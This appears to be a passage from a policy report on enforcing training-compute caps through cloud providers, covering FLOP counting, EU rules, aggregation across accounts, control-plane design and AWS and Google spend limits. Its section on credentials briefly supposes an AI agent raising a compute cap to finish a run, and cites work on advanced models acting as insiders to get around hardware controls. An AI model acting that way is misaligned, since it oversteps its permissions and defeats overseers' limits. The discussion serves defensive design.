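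Sparsity can cause a similar twofold error. Nvidia publishes a second, higher speed rating for calculations in which the chip skips multiplications by zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. The 989 × 10¹² figure is for ordinary, or dense, calculations. If someone used the sparse rating by mistake, 12,000,000 TPP would appear to equal only 379 H100s. A contract that refers to "peak performance" without specifying dense or sparse leaves room for dispute.

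New types of chip raise further questions, such as whether two processors in one package count as one accelerator or two. Weighting by peak speed avoids that problem but does not account for memory, which affects how much of the peak speed a customer can use. If two chips have the same peak speed, the one with faster memory may finish the same job sooner. In a January 2026 rule on exports to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security limited each chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data to and from memory, as well as its TPP.

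### The EU's rules for estimating training compute

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives detailed instructions for estimating training compute, which help developers determine whether the EU's AI Act imposes certain duties on them. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose, and one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk. The cap in the running case is also 10²⁵ FLOP.

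The Commission accepts two methods. The hardware method uses the formula above. For mixed clusters, the peak speed is an average weighted by the number of chips of each type. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50% utilisation gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

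The other method estimates training compute from the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, training compute is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. This method doesn't require a utilisation figure, but only the customer knows P and D. If the customer disclosed them, the method could serve as a cross-check.

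Under either method, the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of number format. Developers may use any approach they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, if they document their assumptions. That tolerance is reasonable for deciding whether a company must notify a regulator, but it is too generous for a cap. The example cluster could perform 30% of 10²⁵ FLOP in 4.4 days, and a customer close to its limit would have an incentive to estimate low.

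The Commission's definition of training is also difficult to use for a cap that the provider enforces. A developer must count the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data that is not public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The developer may leave out evaluations, exploratory research, calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, failed experiments with synthetic data, and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one.

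A provider cannot make most of these distinctions from billing records. A cap on everything the customer runs would count work that the EU rules exclude, so it would be stricter than the EU threshold at the same number. If the customer in the running case spent three of its 14.6 days on evaluations and exploratory experiments, its total under the EU rules would be about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the machines stopped. The parties can count everything and set a higher cap, or use the EU definition and rely on the customer to say what each job was for.

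### Thresholds in proposed agreements

Proposals for international agreements give some idea of the thresholds that advocates of strict limits want. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which, all from 2025, specify thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

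| Proposal | Prohibition above this total | Time for the running cluster to reach it | Prohibition above this speed | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 days | None | 10²² FLOP or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 14.6 days | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 years | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
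| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 years | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The proposed prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, so a private contract cannot simply adopt a consensus figure. The proposals do show how limits on total compute and speed can work together. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the highest speed Miotti and colleagues would allow, a developer would need more than three years to reach their total of 10²⁷ FLOP. At Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, it would reach the same total in 116 days. A cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

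The speed limits also have to specify whether they apply to peak or achieved speed. The running cluster has a peak speed of 1.98 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s but achieves 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It would break a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on peak speed but comply with the same limit on achieved speed.

Scher and colleagues also set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of a model after its main training run. Without this limit, a developer could substantially improve a finished model while using only a small part of the general allowance.

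### Does a fixed cap lose its force?

Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP will therefore probably permit a more capable model next year than it does today. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold intended to cover a particular capability has to fall over time.

If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, then after three years 10²⁵ FLOP will achieve what would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ at the start. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the example cluster performs in less than two days. The real rate is uncertain and may differ between capabilities.

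How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose and length. If the beneficiary wants to keep the customer below a set level of capability, a fixed cap restricts the customer less each year. But a licensor may mainly want to stop the customer from overtaking it. The licensor benefits from many of the same advances, and if it also uses more computing each year, a fixed cap leaves the customer further behind. The parties may be able to ignore gradual progress in a twelve-month agreement, but they could hardly do so in one as long as Microsoft's with OpenAI, which gives Microsoft rights to models until 2032.

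The usual reply to the objection is that the parties can revise the cap. Heim and colleagues recommend constantly re-evaluating regulatory thresholds for this reason. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reassessing the threshold periodically or linking it to a known variable, such as the amount of computing power produced each year. Their proposal concerns which customers a supplier should check, where a rising threshold keeps the number of checks manageable. Linking a cap on capability to chip production would raise the cap as production grows, but the cap would need to fall because a given capability requires less computing over time.

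A schedule of reductions works better, but the parties have to guess in advance how fast to lower the cap. If they halve it every year and training methods become four times as efficient each year, after two years the customer can still achieve four times as much as the original cap allowed. If progress is slower than expected, the customer gives up computing power for no corresponding gain in safety or commercial protection. When the parties disagree about a reduction, the customer can block it by doing nothing if every revision needs both signatures. If the cap instead falls automatically unless the beneficiary agrees to a delay, the customer has to make the case for keeping the current cap.

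Scheduled revision works poorly for sudden advances, such as the one in the opening example, where the developer is paying for access to the licensor's training methods. If those methods double the developer's efficiency, a cap based on its old methods will, from the first day, be twice as permissive as the licensor intended. The parties should therefore allow for the licensed methods in the initial cap, and may want an early review if the developer's models perform much better than expected. *A Narrow Path* has a comparable trigger, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, because it would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, however much computing they use.

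Lowering the cap also makes it easier to evade. Halving a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP four times reduces it to 6.25 × 10²³ FLOP, which 758 H100s can perform in 24 days at 40% utilisation. A customer that could not hide a cluster of 20,000 chips might well hide 758 by renting them from another provider or dividing them among several subsidiaries.

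## Deciding whose use and which jobs count together

A customer that spreads its computing over several subsidiaries or providers can stay under a cap in each place and still exceed it overall. The parties therefore need an aggregation rule to determine which accounts, companies, sites and jobs count together under one cap. If the rule covers too little, the customer can use several times the agreed amount of computing without breaking any limit, but if it covers too much, the cap stops work that nobody meant to restrict.

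### Five possible scopes

Providers bill by account, which a customer can usually divide into projects for teams or products. A corporate group, meaning a parent company and the companies it controls, may hold many accounts. A workload is a set of jobs that serve one purpose, such as training one model. The broadest scope covers all the compute a customer uses at all providers and, ideally, on its own hardware.

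| Scope | What counts together | Who knows what belongs in it | What the cap misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Jobs in one subdivision of an account | Provider | Other projects in the account |
| Account | Everything billed to one account | Provider | The customer's other accounts |
| Corporate group | Accounts of companies under common control | Provider, after checking ownership | Contractors and other providers |
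| Workload | Jobs that serve one purpose | Customer | Other workloads and undeclared jobs |
| All providers | The customer's use everywhere | Only the customer, unless providers pool their records | Use that nobody reports |

The parties can combine these scopes. The licensor in the opening example probably wants a cap on all training by the developer's corporate group at every provider, which is the hardest combination to measure.

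### Four accounts under one cap each

Suppose the developer in the running case has four research teams, each with its own account at the same provider and 5,000 of the 20,000 chips. The contract caps each account at 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, each team does about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reaches its cap after 58 days. The developer has then done 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet every account in the provider's records is within its limit. Ten accounts would raise the total allowed to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the customer can set its own limit by choosing how many accounts to open.

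The four teams might have trained four separate models or worked on a single one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as examples of models trained across several clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. A beneficiary that fears one very capable model would worry much more about a single run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP than about four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the developer in the opening example promised to use no more than 10²⁵ FLOP for training in total, and a cap on each account does not enforce that promise, whether the teams trained one model or four.

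Companies often give each team its own account to keep budgets apart, but a customer can also split its use across accounts deliberately to stay under the cap. Heim and colleagues compare this with structuring in banking, where a customer breaks a large payment into smaller ones so that none triggers a report. In either case, the cap fails because it applies to each account separately and the customer can open more accounts. If the four accounts are all with one provider, the provider can simply add up their use and apply one cap to the total.

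### An account-wide cap can stop the wrong work

Now suppose the developer has one account and uses 15,000 chips for training and 5,000 to answer its users' questions. If both groups run at 40% utilisation, the account reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after 14.6 days. The provider then stops all 20,000 chips, which takes the developer's product offline. The developer has used 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training, three quarters of what the licensor meant to allow.

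Waiting to train would not help, because the 5,000 chips that serve users would alone do about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The developer therefore could not keep running its product under a twelve-month cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on the whole account. The parties could raise the cap to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to make room for both, but the developer could then move chips from its product to training and train with up to seven times the intended amount of compute.

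To protect the product without loosening the training limit, the parties have to treat training and inference separately, so someone has to classify each job as one or the other.

### Why providers can limit accounts more easily

A provider links every chip it allocates to an account to know whom to bill and whose programs may run there. It can use the same record to count each account's use and refuse further requests. But a workload exists mainly in the customer's software. As Heim and colleagues point out, a customer can use the same accelerators to do one large training run, do several small ones or run a finished model. The provider would charge the same amount in each case.

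The provider can tell from its network layout which machines are able to work on the same job, and heavy traffic between them suggests that they are. But the customer may stop a job, resize it, or continue it elsewhere a week later, and the provider cannot see that both parts trained the same model.

Providers can enforce compute limits on accounts today, but accounts correspond poorly to what most beneficiaries want to limit. Workloads correspond better, but limiting them means relying on the customer's labels. A practical design would set a hard cap on the combined use of all the customer's accounts and use declared workloads only to decide what to exempt.

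### What belongs to a training workload

Even an honest customer needs a definition of a workload before it can label its jobs. The parties could, for example, define a workload by the model's weights (its parameters). The workload would then include every job that changed the weights of the model, or of any earlier model whose weights it inherited, and every job that generated private data for that training. The parties would still have to settle several difficult cases.

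Resumed training runs are the easiest case. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can restart from them at any time. If each restart counted as a new workload with its own allowance, the cap would never limit training. The European Commission avoids this in its guidelines by counting the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model, including weights it starts from or merges. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has a similar rule in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. If a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further, the Forum treats them as one model and adds up all their computation.

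Whether to count failed runs is more contentious. The Forum leaves out versions and branches that the developer discards, because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. That makes sense if the count is meant to indicate what one model can do, but it would seriously weaken a cap on a developer's total training. A developer could train ten candidates with 10²⁴ FLOP each, keep the best and report only a tenth of the compute it used.

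Counting every failure also has a drawback. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that final training runs are a small share of research and development spending on computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments would therefore use up most of a cap that counted everything, unless the parties allowed for them when setting it. Epoch AI adds that experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If the provider counts every chip at its peak speed, experiments take up even more of the allowance relative to the work they do.

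There is a good case for an exception when the provider's own hardware fails. If that happens six hours after the last checkpoint, the running cluster loses about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP of work, nearly 2% of the cap. The provider could confirm the fault from its maintenance records and credit the lost time without relying on the customer's account.

Fine-tuning raises the question of whose computing counts toward the cap. Suppose the customer downloads a model that another company trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and trains it further with 3 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. A licensor worried about the model's capability would count the total, while one that only wants to limit the customer's own effort would count just the customer's share. Under EU law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of its provider only if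 the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold spares small firms a regulatory burden, but in a cap it would let the customer add almost 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the downloaded model without using any of its allowance, and then do the same with another model.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Definitions of training used to matter less, because one stage dominated the total. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pre-training, the initial stage on a large body of text, at 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, including synthetic data generated by AI models. The names of the stages are also becoming less reliable. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities, describes a recipe that merges pre-training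 and the later stages into a single stage on synthetic text. A contract that counted only "pre-training" or only "fine-tuning" would be hard to apply to such a model.

Generating training data can take as much hardware as training on it. In *RODS* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to use software tools on eight A100 chips, an older Nvidia accelerator, while a larger model generated practice tasks on eight more. Each group of chips ran for about 56 hours, or 448 accelerator-hours. The generating chips did fewer operations because they did not calculate changes to any weights, but a cap that ignored data generation would have missed half the chips.

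*RODS* used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a contract that exempts all inference also exempts a large part of this kind of training.

Under the Commission's rule, developers must count the computing behind private synthetic data, including discarded samples. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks the EU to drop this rule. It argues that the computing spent on synthetic data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix, because developers are unlikely to use a whole generated dataset. This is a fair objection when measuring a single model, since a developer may generate data for several models or for none. It is a much weaker objection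 to counting this computing toward a cap, because developers generate more than they need so that they can select the best, and a customer would have every reason to shift effort into generation if it didn't count.

The hardest case is a product whose conversations later become training data. Counting all of its inference would use up the allowance, but counting none would let the customer avoid the limit by describing data generation as a product. The parties could count inference that the customer would not have run except to produce training data, and exclude answers delivered to outside users. Providers meter the data that leaves their machines, so they can roughly check whether anybody received the answers.

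An agreement also needs a rule for models that help train other models. The Commission does not count the computing used to train reward models, which score another model's attempts. A provider cannot easily separate reward-model training from other training jobs, so a cap that includes it is simpler to operate.

### Adding up companies under common ownership

A common-ownership rule applies one cap to all companies under the same control. The provider therefore has to identify each customer's beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls it. Heim and colleagues suggest adopting a practice from banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on high-risk customers. Commissioning reports on every cloud customer would be too expensive, but few customers rent enough chips to matter. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers such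 checks technically straightforward at a single provider but difficult to coordinate across several.

The parties also have to decide how large an ownership stake makes two companies count as one. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after their 2025 agreement. A rule that combined companies linked by a 25% stake would put the two under one cap, while a rule that required a majority would give them separate caps. A low threshold can combine companies that share an investor but no staff, data or plans, and one of them could then use up another's allowance, while a high threshold misses joint ventures and minority partners that work closely together.

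Grouping accounts by ownership also misses contractors. If the developer pays an unrelated firm to train a model for it, the firm's account belongs to another group, so the rule needs to cover computing done on the developer's behalf as well as by its subsidiaries. Similarly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat several systems with a combined purpose as one, so that companies cannot avoid the rules by splitting them up.

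### Registering jobs and counting the rest

Mandatory registration would require the customer to declare each large job before it starts. The entry could list the accounts and chips involved, the job's purpose, and any earlier model whose weights it uses. The provider could then add up jobs that belong to one workload, even if they run in different accounts or months apart. Developers can keep such records. For example, the compute statement in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks down by experiment about 48,000 accelerator-hours from the original study. It attributes about 1,000 of those hours to failed runs, calibration and pilots, and lists another 3,500 for generating data.

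Even when jobs must be registered, a customer can omit one. Scher and Thiergart propose that a data centre keep a register of what its chips do, let a verifier check it, and show that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation. In the running example, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need at least 2.8 million of those hours, even at the chips' full 16-bit speed. But if the customer has already registered 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, a hidden run of only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the cap. That run would take about 560,000 chip-hours, so the verifier would have to account for 96% of the cluster's time.

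Default counting eases this burden. The provider treats every unregistered hour as training and counts it at peak speed, so 500,000 unregistered hours would use up 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the allowance. This gives the customer a reason to keep the register complete. The main drawback is that honest mistakes also use up the allowance. When user demand surges on a weekend, engineers may add machines before anyone registers them, so the customer will want a few days to correct the record. Registration also reveals research plans, and small jobs would create a lot of paperwork unless the parties exempt those below a set size.

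Default counting does not catch a customer that registers training as inference. An agreement could guard against this by granting the inference exemption only on machines that cannot efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow connections to the outside. The outside connections are fast enough for text answers but too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange in distributed training. Such a group could still generate synthetic data for the main training run, because that data is also text, so the exemption would need a separate rule about where the outputs go.

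### Use elsewhere and pooled reporting

Everything so far assumes that the provider can see the machines a customer uses. But a provider does not know what the customer rents from other providers or runs on its own hardware, which Ansari names as the main limitation of provider records. If the customer uploads a partly trained model, the provider may notice a large file arriving but cannot tell how much computing went into it.

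Customers can also buy the results of computing without renting any chips. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* used about $2,800 of access to outside companies' models to generate data for comparison with its own methods. In *It's All Training*, a leading outside model supplied examples for training the smaller models that generated the dataset. The outside company's provider would have recorded that computing under that company's account. The price of bought data gives only a rough idea of the FLOP used to produce it, so a rule that counts such data will probably need to limit it separately, for instance by the amount of text.

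Providers of rented machines could pool their figures. Heim and colleagues suggest a system for exchanging information that protects customers' privacy. They warn that details of customers' training runs are commercially sensitive and may raise competition concerns if rival providers share them. A verifier could reduce both problems by collecting one total from each provider and not showing it to the others. The verifier would still have to match customers that use different company names, and the combined total would be only as current as the slowest provider's report.

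The parties could avoid most of the data exchange by dividing the cap between providers in advance. One provider might enforce a limit of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another a limit of 4 × 10²⁴, and the customer would promise to use no others. Neither provider would need the other's data. The customer would lose flexibility, because it could not move unused allowance from one provider to the other without the beneficiary's agreement.

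Heim and colleagues are fairly optimistic that splitting work across providers is impractical at the largest scale. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below a threshold set just above current models. This reasoning helps a regulator looking for the next generation, but it is of little use to a licensor with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, because a customer could double the agreed amount by using just two providers.

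Providers' reports don't cover hardware that the customer owns. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register of chips, with records of who holds them, that would cover privately owned machines. No such register exists, so a private beneficiary has to rely on the customer's own list of its hardware and a right to inspect it.

### Signs that the scope is wrong

A scope is probably too narrow if several accounts finish the period just below their caps, or if new accounts appear whenever an old one nears its cap. Another sign is a model that would have taken more compute to train than the provider recorded. If the customer publishes a language model with 200 billion parameters and says it was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the 6 × P × D approximation gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the provider counted only 9 × 10²⁴, most of the training must have happened elsewhere or in accounts that the cap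 does not cover.

One sign that the scope is too broad is that the cap stops products while little training is under way. Another is that the customer keeps asking for emergency exemptions. The customer may also move its inference to another provider, which leaves the beneficiary with less information than before.

The verifier can test the scope by listing all accounts that share an owner, a payer, administrators or model files, and adding up their use over the same period. It should count computing only once if one company rents it and passes it on to another. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has used 9 × 10²⁴, one subsidiary 8 × 10²⁴, a second subsidiary 6 × 10²⁴ and a contractor 4 × 10²⁴. Each account is below the cap, but the corporate group has used 2.3 × 10²⁵ and all four together 2.7 × 10²⁵. If the second subsidiary only served users and the contractor trained models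 for the developer, the training total is 2.1 × 10²⁵, more than twice the cap. Whether that is a breach depends on the contract. If it capped each account separately, the customer has not breached it, and the beneficiary will have to negotiate a wider scope.

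## Placing the limit beyond the customer's control

Once the parties have decided which accounts share a cap, the provider has to stop all of them when their combined use reaches it, and the customer must not be able to reverse the stop. Cloud companies already have most of the technical parts for this. But they built their spending limits to protect customers from unexpected bills, so customers can usually raise or remove the limits.

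### From a request for chips to a stop

The developer in the running case wants 20,000 chips and has a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counted at peak speed. In an illustrative design, the provider's control plane grants computing time in six-hour blocks.

1. The customer submits a job that asks for 20,000 chips.
2. The control plane finds every account that the aggregation rule places under the cap and looks up how much of their joint allowance is left.
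3. It deducts six hours of use at peak speed, about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, before any chip starts work.
4. It starts the machines and sets a timer, outside the customer's software, that will stop them after six hours.
5. Shortly before the six hours end, the job asks for another block. The control plane deducts it from the allowance or, if too little is left, refuses.
6. After a refusal, the customer has until the end of the current block to save a checkpoint. The provider's system then stops the machines and rejects any attempt to restart them.

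The customer can run 58 full blocks. That leaves about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which the control plane can grant as a final block of about three hours. If a job ends early, the control plane returns the unused part of its block to the allowance.

Deducting each block in advance prevents two jobs from using the same allowance. Suppose 5 × 10²³ FLOP remain and two teams each request 4 × 10²³ at the same moment. A control plane that checked only past use would find enough for either job and start both. One that deducts the first request immediately has only 10²³ FLOP left and refuses the second. It also doesn't need to wait for usage records, which can arrive hours late.

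The timer stops the machines unless they receive a renewal. If they instead kept running until they received a command to stop, a broken connection would let them run past the cap.

### Credentials that the customer must not hold

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program act in the provider's systems. The customer needs credentials to submit jobs, stop them and manage its own data. It must not hold any that would let it change the cap or the remaining balance, remove an account from the joint total, switch off the meter, or restart machines that the provider has stopped.

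Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can group their accounts into an organisation and set common policies for them. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes these policies as limits on what users and roles in the organisation can do. A developer could use one to forbid its engineers from starting new accelerators. But *SCPs, RCPs, and a kill switch*, an issue of the engineering newsletter AWS Fundamentals, warns that such policies do not restrict the root user of the management account, which administers the whole organisation. The root credentials are the most powerful, but they are easy to overlook because few people use them. If the developer holds the management account, the policy binds its engineers but not whoever has the root password. For the policy to bind the developer itself, the provider or verifier would have to hold the management account, and the developer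 would have to run its jobs in the other accounts.

*Service Control Policies*, from the UK government sandbox NDX:Try AWS, documents a working example of this separation. The sandbox's operator applies 19 policies to the accounts that people use. It restricts active accounts to keep costs down and write-protects any account it quarantines.

The restrictions on administrators should also apply to software agents. A developer may give an AI agent broad access so that it can manage training runs, and Google Cloud lets programs as well as people change spending caps. An agent told to finish a run could raise a cap without anyone at the company deciding to break the agreement. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises earlier hardware proposals for guarding mainly against people who should not have the chips, when an advanced model running on those chips could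 itself act as an insider and try to get around a control. If nobody at the customer holds a credential that can change the cap, the customer cannot pass one to an agent. The provider should also keep such credentials from its own agents, especially any that handle customers' requests.

### Two approvals and a permanent log

Even when the provider holds the credentials, the beneficiary still depends on the provider's staff. A salesperson may want to raise the limit to please a large customer, or an impostor may persuade a support engineer that an increase is urgent. The parties can reduce this risk by requiring both the provider and the beneficiary to approve any increase.

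The beneficiary would approve an increase by digitally signing a message that states the account group, the old cap, the new cap and an expiry date. The control plane would reject the change if the signature were missing or if any of those details differed from the requested change. It would accept each signature only once. A sudden reduction could stop the customer's work, so the control plane could require that any reduction be signed by the customer or already scheduled in the contract.

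The provider should record every request, approval, refusal and change in a log that nobody can edit. A common technique is to include in each entry a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the previous entry. If someone deletes or alters an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The provider could still rebuild the whole log, so the beneficiary should receive a copy of each entry as soon as the provider makes it.

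The AWS and Google Cloud spending limits described below have no such two-party rule. On Google Cloud, an authorised user can lift a cap that has just stopped a service by selecting "Lift spend cap" and then "Confirm".

### How much the provider controls

The six steps work best on a shared cloud service, where the customer sends each job to the provider and the provider's software starts it. The provider can then refuse one training job and still serve the customer's other requests.

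In a managed cluster, the provider runs the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, but the customer may have administrator rights on the machines themselves. The customer's engineers could log in and start a program without going through the scheduler. The provider therefore has to place the timer on the machines as well as on the jobs.

A large developer may instead rent dedicated machines for months and run its own scheduler on them. The provider then receives one request for all 20,000 chips and sees none of the jobs. It can still divide the allocation into six-hour blocks and withdraw the machines when the allowance runs out, but it may be able to enforce the withdrawal only by cutting off the network or the power.

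Disconnecting the cluster from the internet would not stop a training run, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other. The provider would have to cut the connections between servers. If each server holds eight chips, this would leave 2,500 separate machines that could no longer train one large model. They could still run smaller jobs, such as generating synthetic data, and their combined FLOP per second would be almost as high as before. Of these measures, only cutting power stops all computing, but the customer loses any work since its last checkpoint. A sensible order would be to warn the customer, allow time for a checkpoint, cut the connections between servers and then switch the servers off.

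The provider must also keep control of the management hardware in each server, which can turn the machine on remotely. Some customers with dedicated machines have access to this hardware so they can restart a crashed server. If they kept that access after a stop, they could turn the cluster back on.

### What AWS and Google Cloud offer

In 2026 AWS and Google Cloud began offering spending limits that stop services instead of only sending a warning. The table compares these with organisation policies and with quotas, which limit how many machines an account can run at once.

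| Tool | Who can raise or remove the limit | What it covers | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS spend limit | Project owner | Monthly cost of one project | All resources in the project |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Billing administrators and project owners | Monthly cost of one service in one project | New requests to that service |
| Gemini project cap | Project owner | One project's monthly spending on Google's Gemini models | New requests to those models |
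| AWS organisation policy | Whoever controls the management account | Chosen actions in the other accounts | The forbidden actions, but not machines already running |
| Machine quota | Usually the provider, at the customer's request | Number of machines in use at once | Requests for more machines |

*A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) reports that AWS announced its spend limits in September 2026. They stop more than the other tools in the table, because AWS pauses an entire project when it reaches its limit. However, the project's owner can raise the limit to reactivate the project, or remove the limit, and either change takes effect immediately. AWS still offers the feature to only some customers and intends it mainly for experiments and sandboxes. A customer can apply it to at most ten projects and cannot set a combined limit across them, so the tool could not enforce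 one cap over a corporate group.

With optional controls turned on, AWS can block new machines about seven days before it expects a project to reach the limit, and shut down the most expensive resources about four days before. To shut down a rented virtual machine, AWS copies its attached disks and then terminates it, so anything held only in memory is lost. If a customer has reserved capacity to run a model it has fine-tuned on AWS's Bedrock service, AWS deletes both the reservation and the model's weights. AWS also permanently deletes a paused project's data if nobody acts for 90 days. A customer that could not lift its own cap might lose everything while waiting for the beneficiary's consent, so a provider that adapted this tool would have to disable the deletions.

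*Managed policies for your organization* describes an AWS policy that no user in a project can change. It prevents users from closing the account, removing it from the organisation or altering the roles AWS uses to manage it. As a project nears its spend limit, other policies block new machines, clusters and training jobs. A provider could combine these controls into a real compute cap by keeping for itself the right to change the limit and adding a command that stops running machines.

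Google Cloud's spend caps entered public preview on 27 July 2026 (Google Cloud, *Cloud Billing release notes*) and became generally available in November (InfoQ, *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets*, 2026). They work for only four services: the Gemini API, which lets programs use Google's models; the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI; and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' own code. They do not stop Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines (Aleinikov, *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, 2026). A developer that trained its models on rented virtual machines could therefore keep training them while a spend cap blocked its other services.

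According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Google blocks new requests when a customer reaches the cap, but completes those already in progress and leaves persistent machines running. At the start of the next month, it automatically lifts the block and resets the spending count to zero. Reaching the cap on 30 November would therefore block new requests for a day at most, and a customer could spend the full amount twelve times a year.

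If a user manually lifts the cap, it does not apply again that month unless someone raises the amount. The customer can also get around an active cap by moving the project to another billing account, because Google then deletes the project's caps and restores service. This would be convenient for a customer reorganising its accounts, but it would be a serious loophole in a compute-use agreement.

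Google Cloud has a separate permission for managing spend caps, so a customer could in principle give it to an outside verifier and withdraw it from its own staff. But as long as the customer administers its own permissions, it can reverse the change.

Gemini project caps cover even less, because they limit only what a customer pays to use Google's models and don't affect training on rented chips. Google introduced them in March 2026, in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, as monthly dollar limits that project owners set and can change or disable. They could still limit how much synthetic data a developer generates with Google's models.

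Mynavi News reports that Google also sets a monthly cap on the whole billing account, separate from the customer's project caps. Like the cap in the opening example, it covers several projects together, and the customer does not choose the amount. However, it rises automatically as the customer moves to higher usage tiers, which depend on past use and payments, whereas a beneficiary would want it to stay fixed.

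Quotas give the provider more control, since the customer usually has to ask for an increase. But they limit only how many chips the customer can use at once, so total compute keeps growing if the customer uses those chips all year. The provider also decides on increases with its own business in mind, and the beneficiary has no say unless the contract gives it one.

AWS Fundamentals describes a setup that combines several of these tools. A group of test accounts has a monthly budget of $50, and when spending reaches 80% of the budget, AWS automatically applies a policy that blocks further actions. The same method could support a much larger cap if the provider held the management account and set the limit in FLOP, counted at peak speed, instead of dollars.

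### Limits built into the chips

All these tools depend on the provider's software and staff. Researchers have proposed moving the limit into the hardware, which would help if the beneficiary does not trust the provider or if the customer owns its chips.

The simplest proposal is a FLOP cap on each chip. The chip would count its own operations and, once it had used up its allowance, stop until it received a licence for more. The chip would therefore hold the balance that the provider's control plane holds in the six steps above. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that a chip could check a licence without an internet connection, because the licence could be delivered on physical media. They estimated in 2025 that a version in firmware, the basic software that runs the chip, would need less than a year of research. They rated its resistance to tampering as low, and a customer might also forge licences.

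A limit on each chip also does not limit the total. If the 20,000 chips in the running case shared the cap equally, each would have an allowance of 1.25 × 10²¹ FLOP. A customer with 40,000 such chips could do twice the agreed amount of work without any chip exceeding its allowance. Whoever issues the licences therefore has to add up the use of all the chips, as the provider would.

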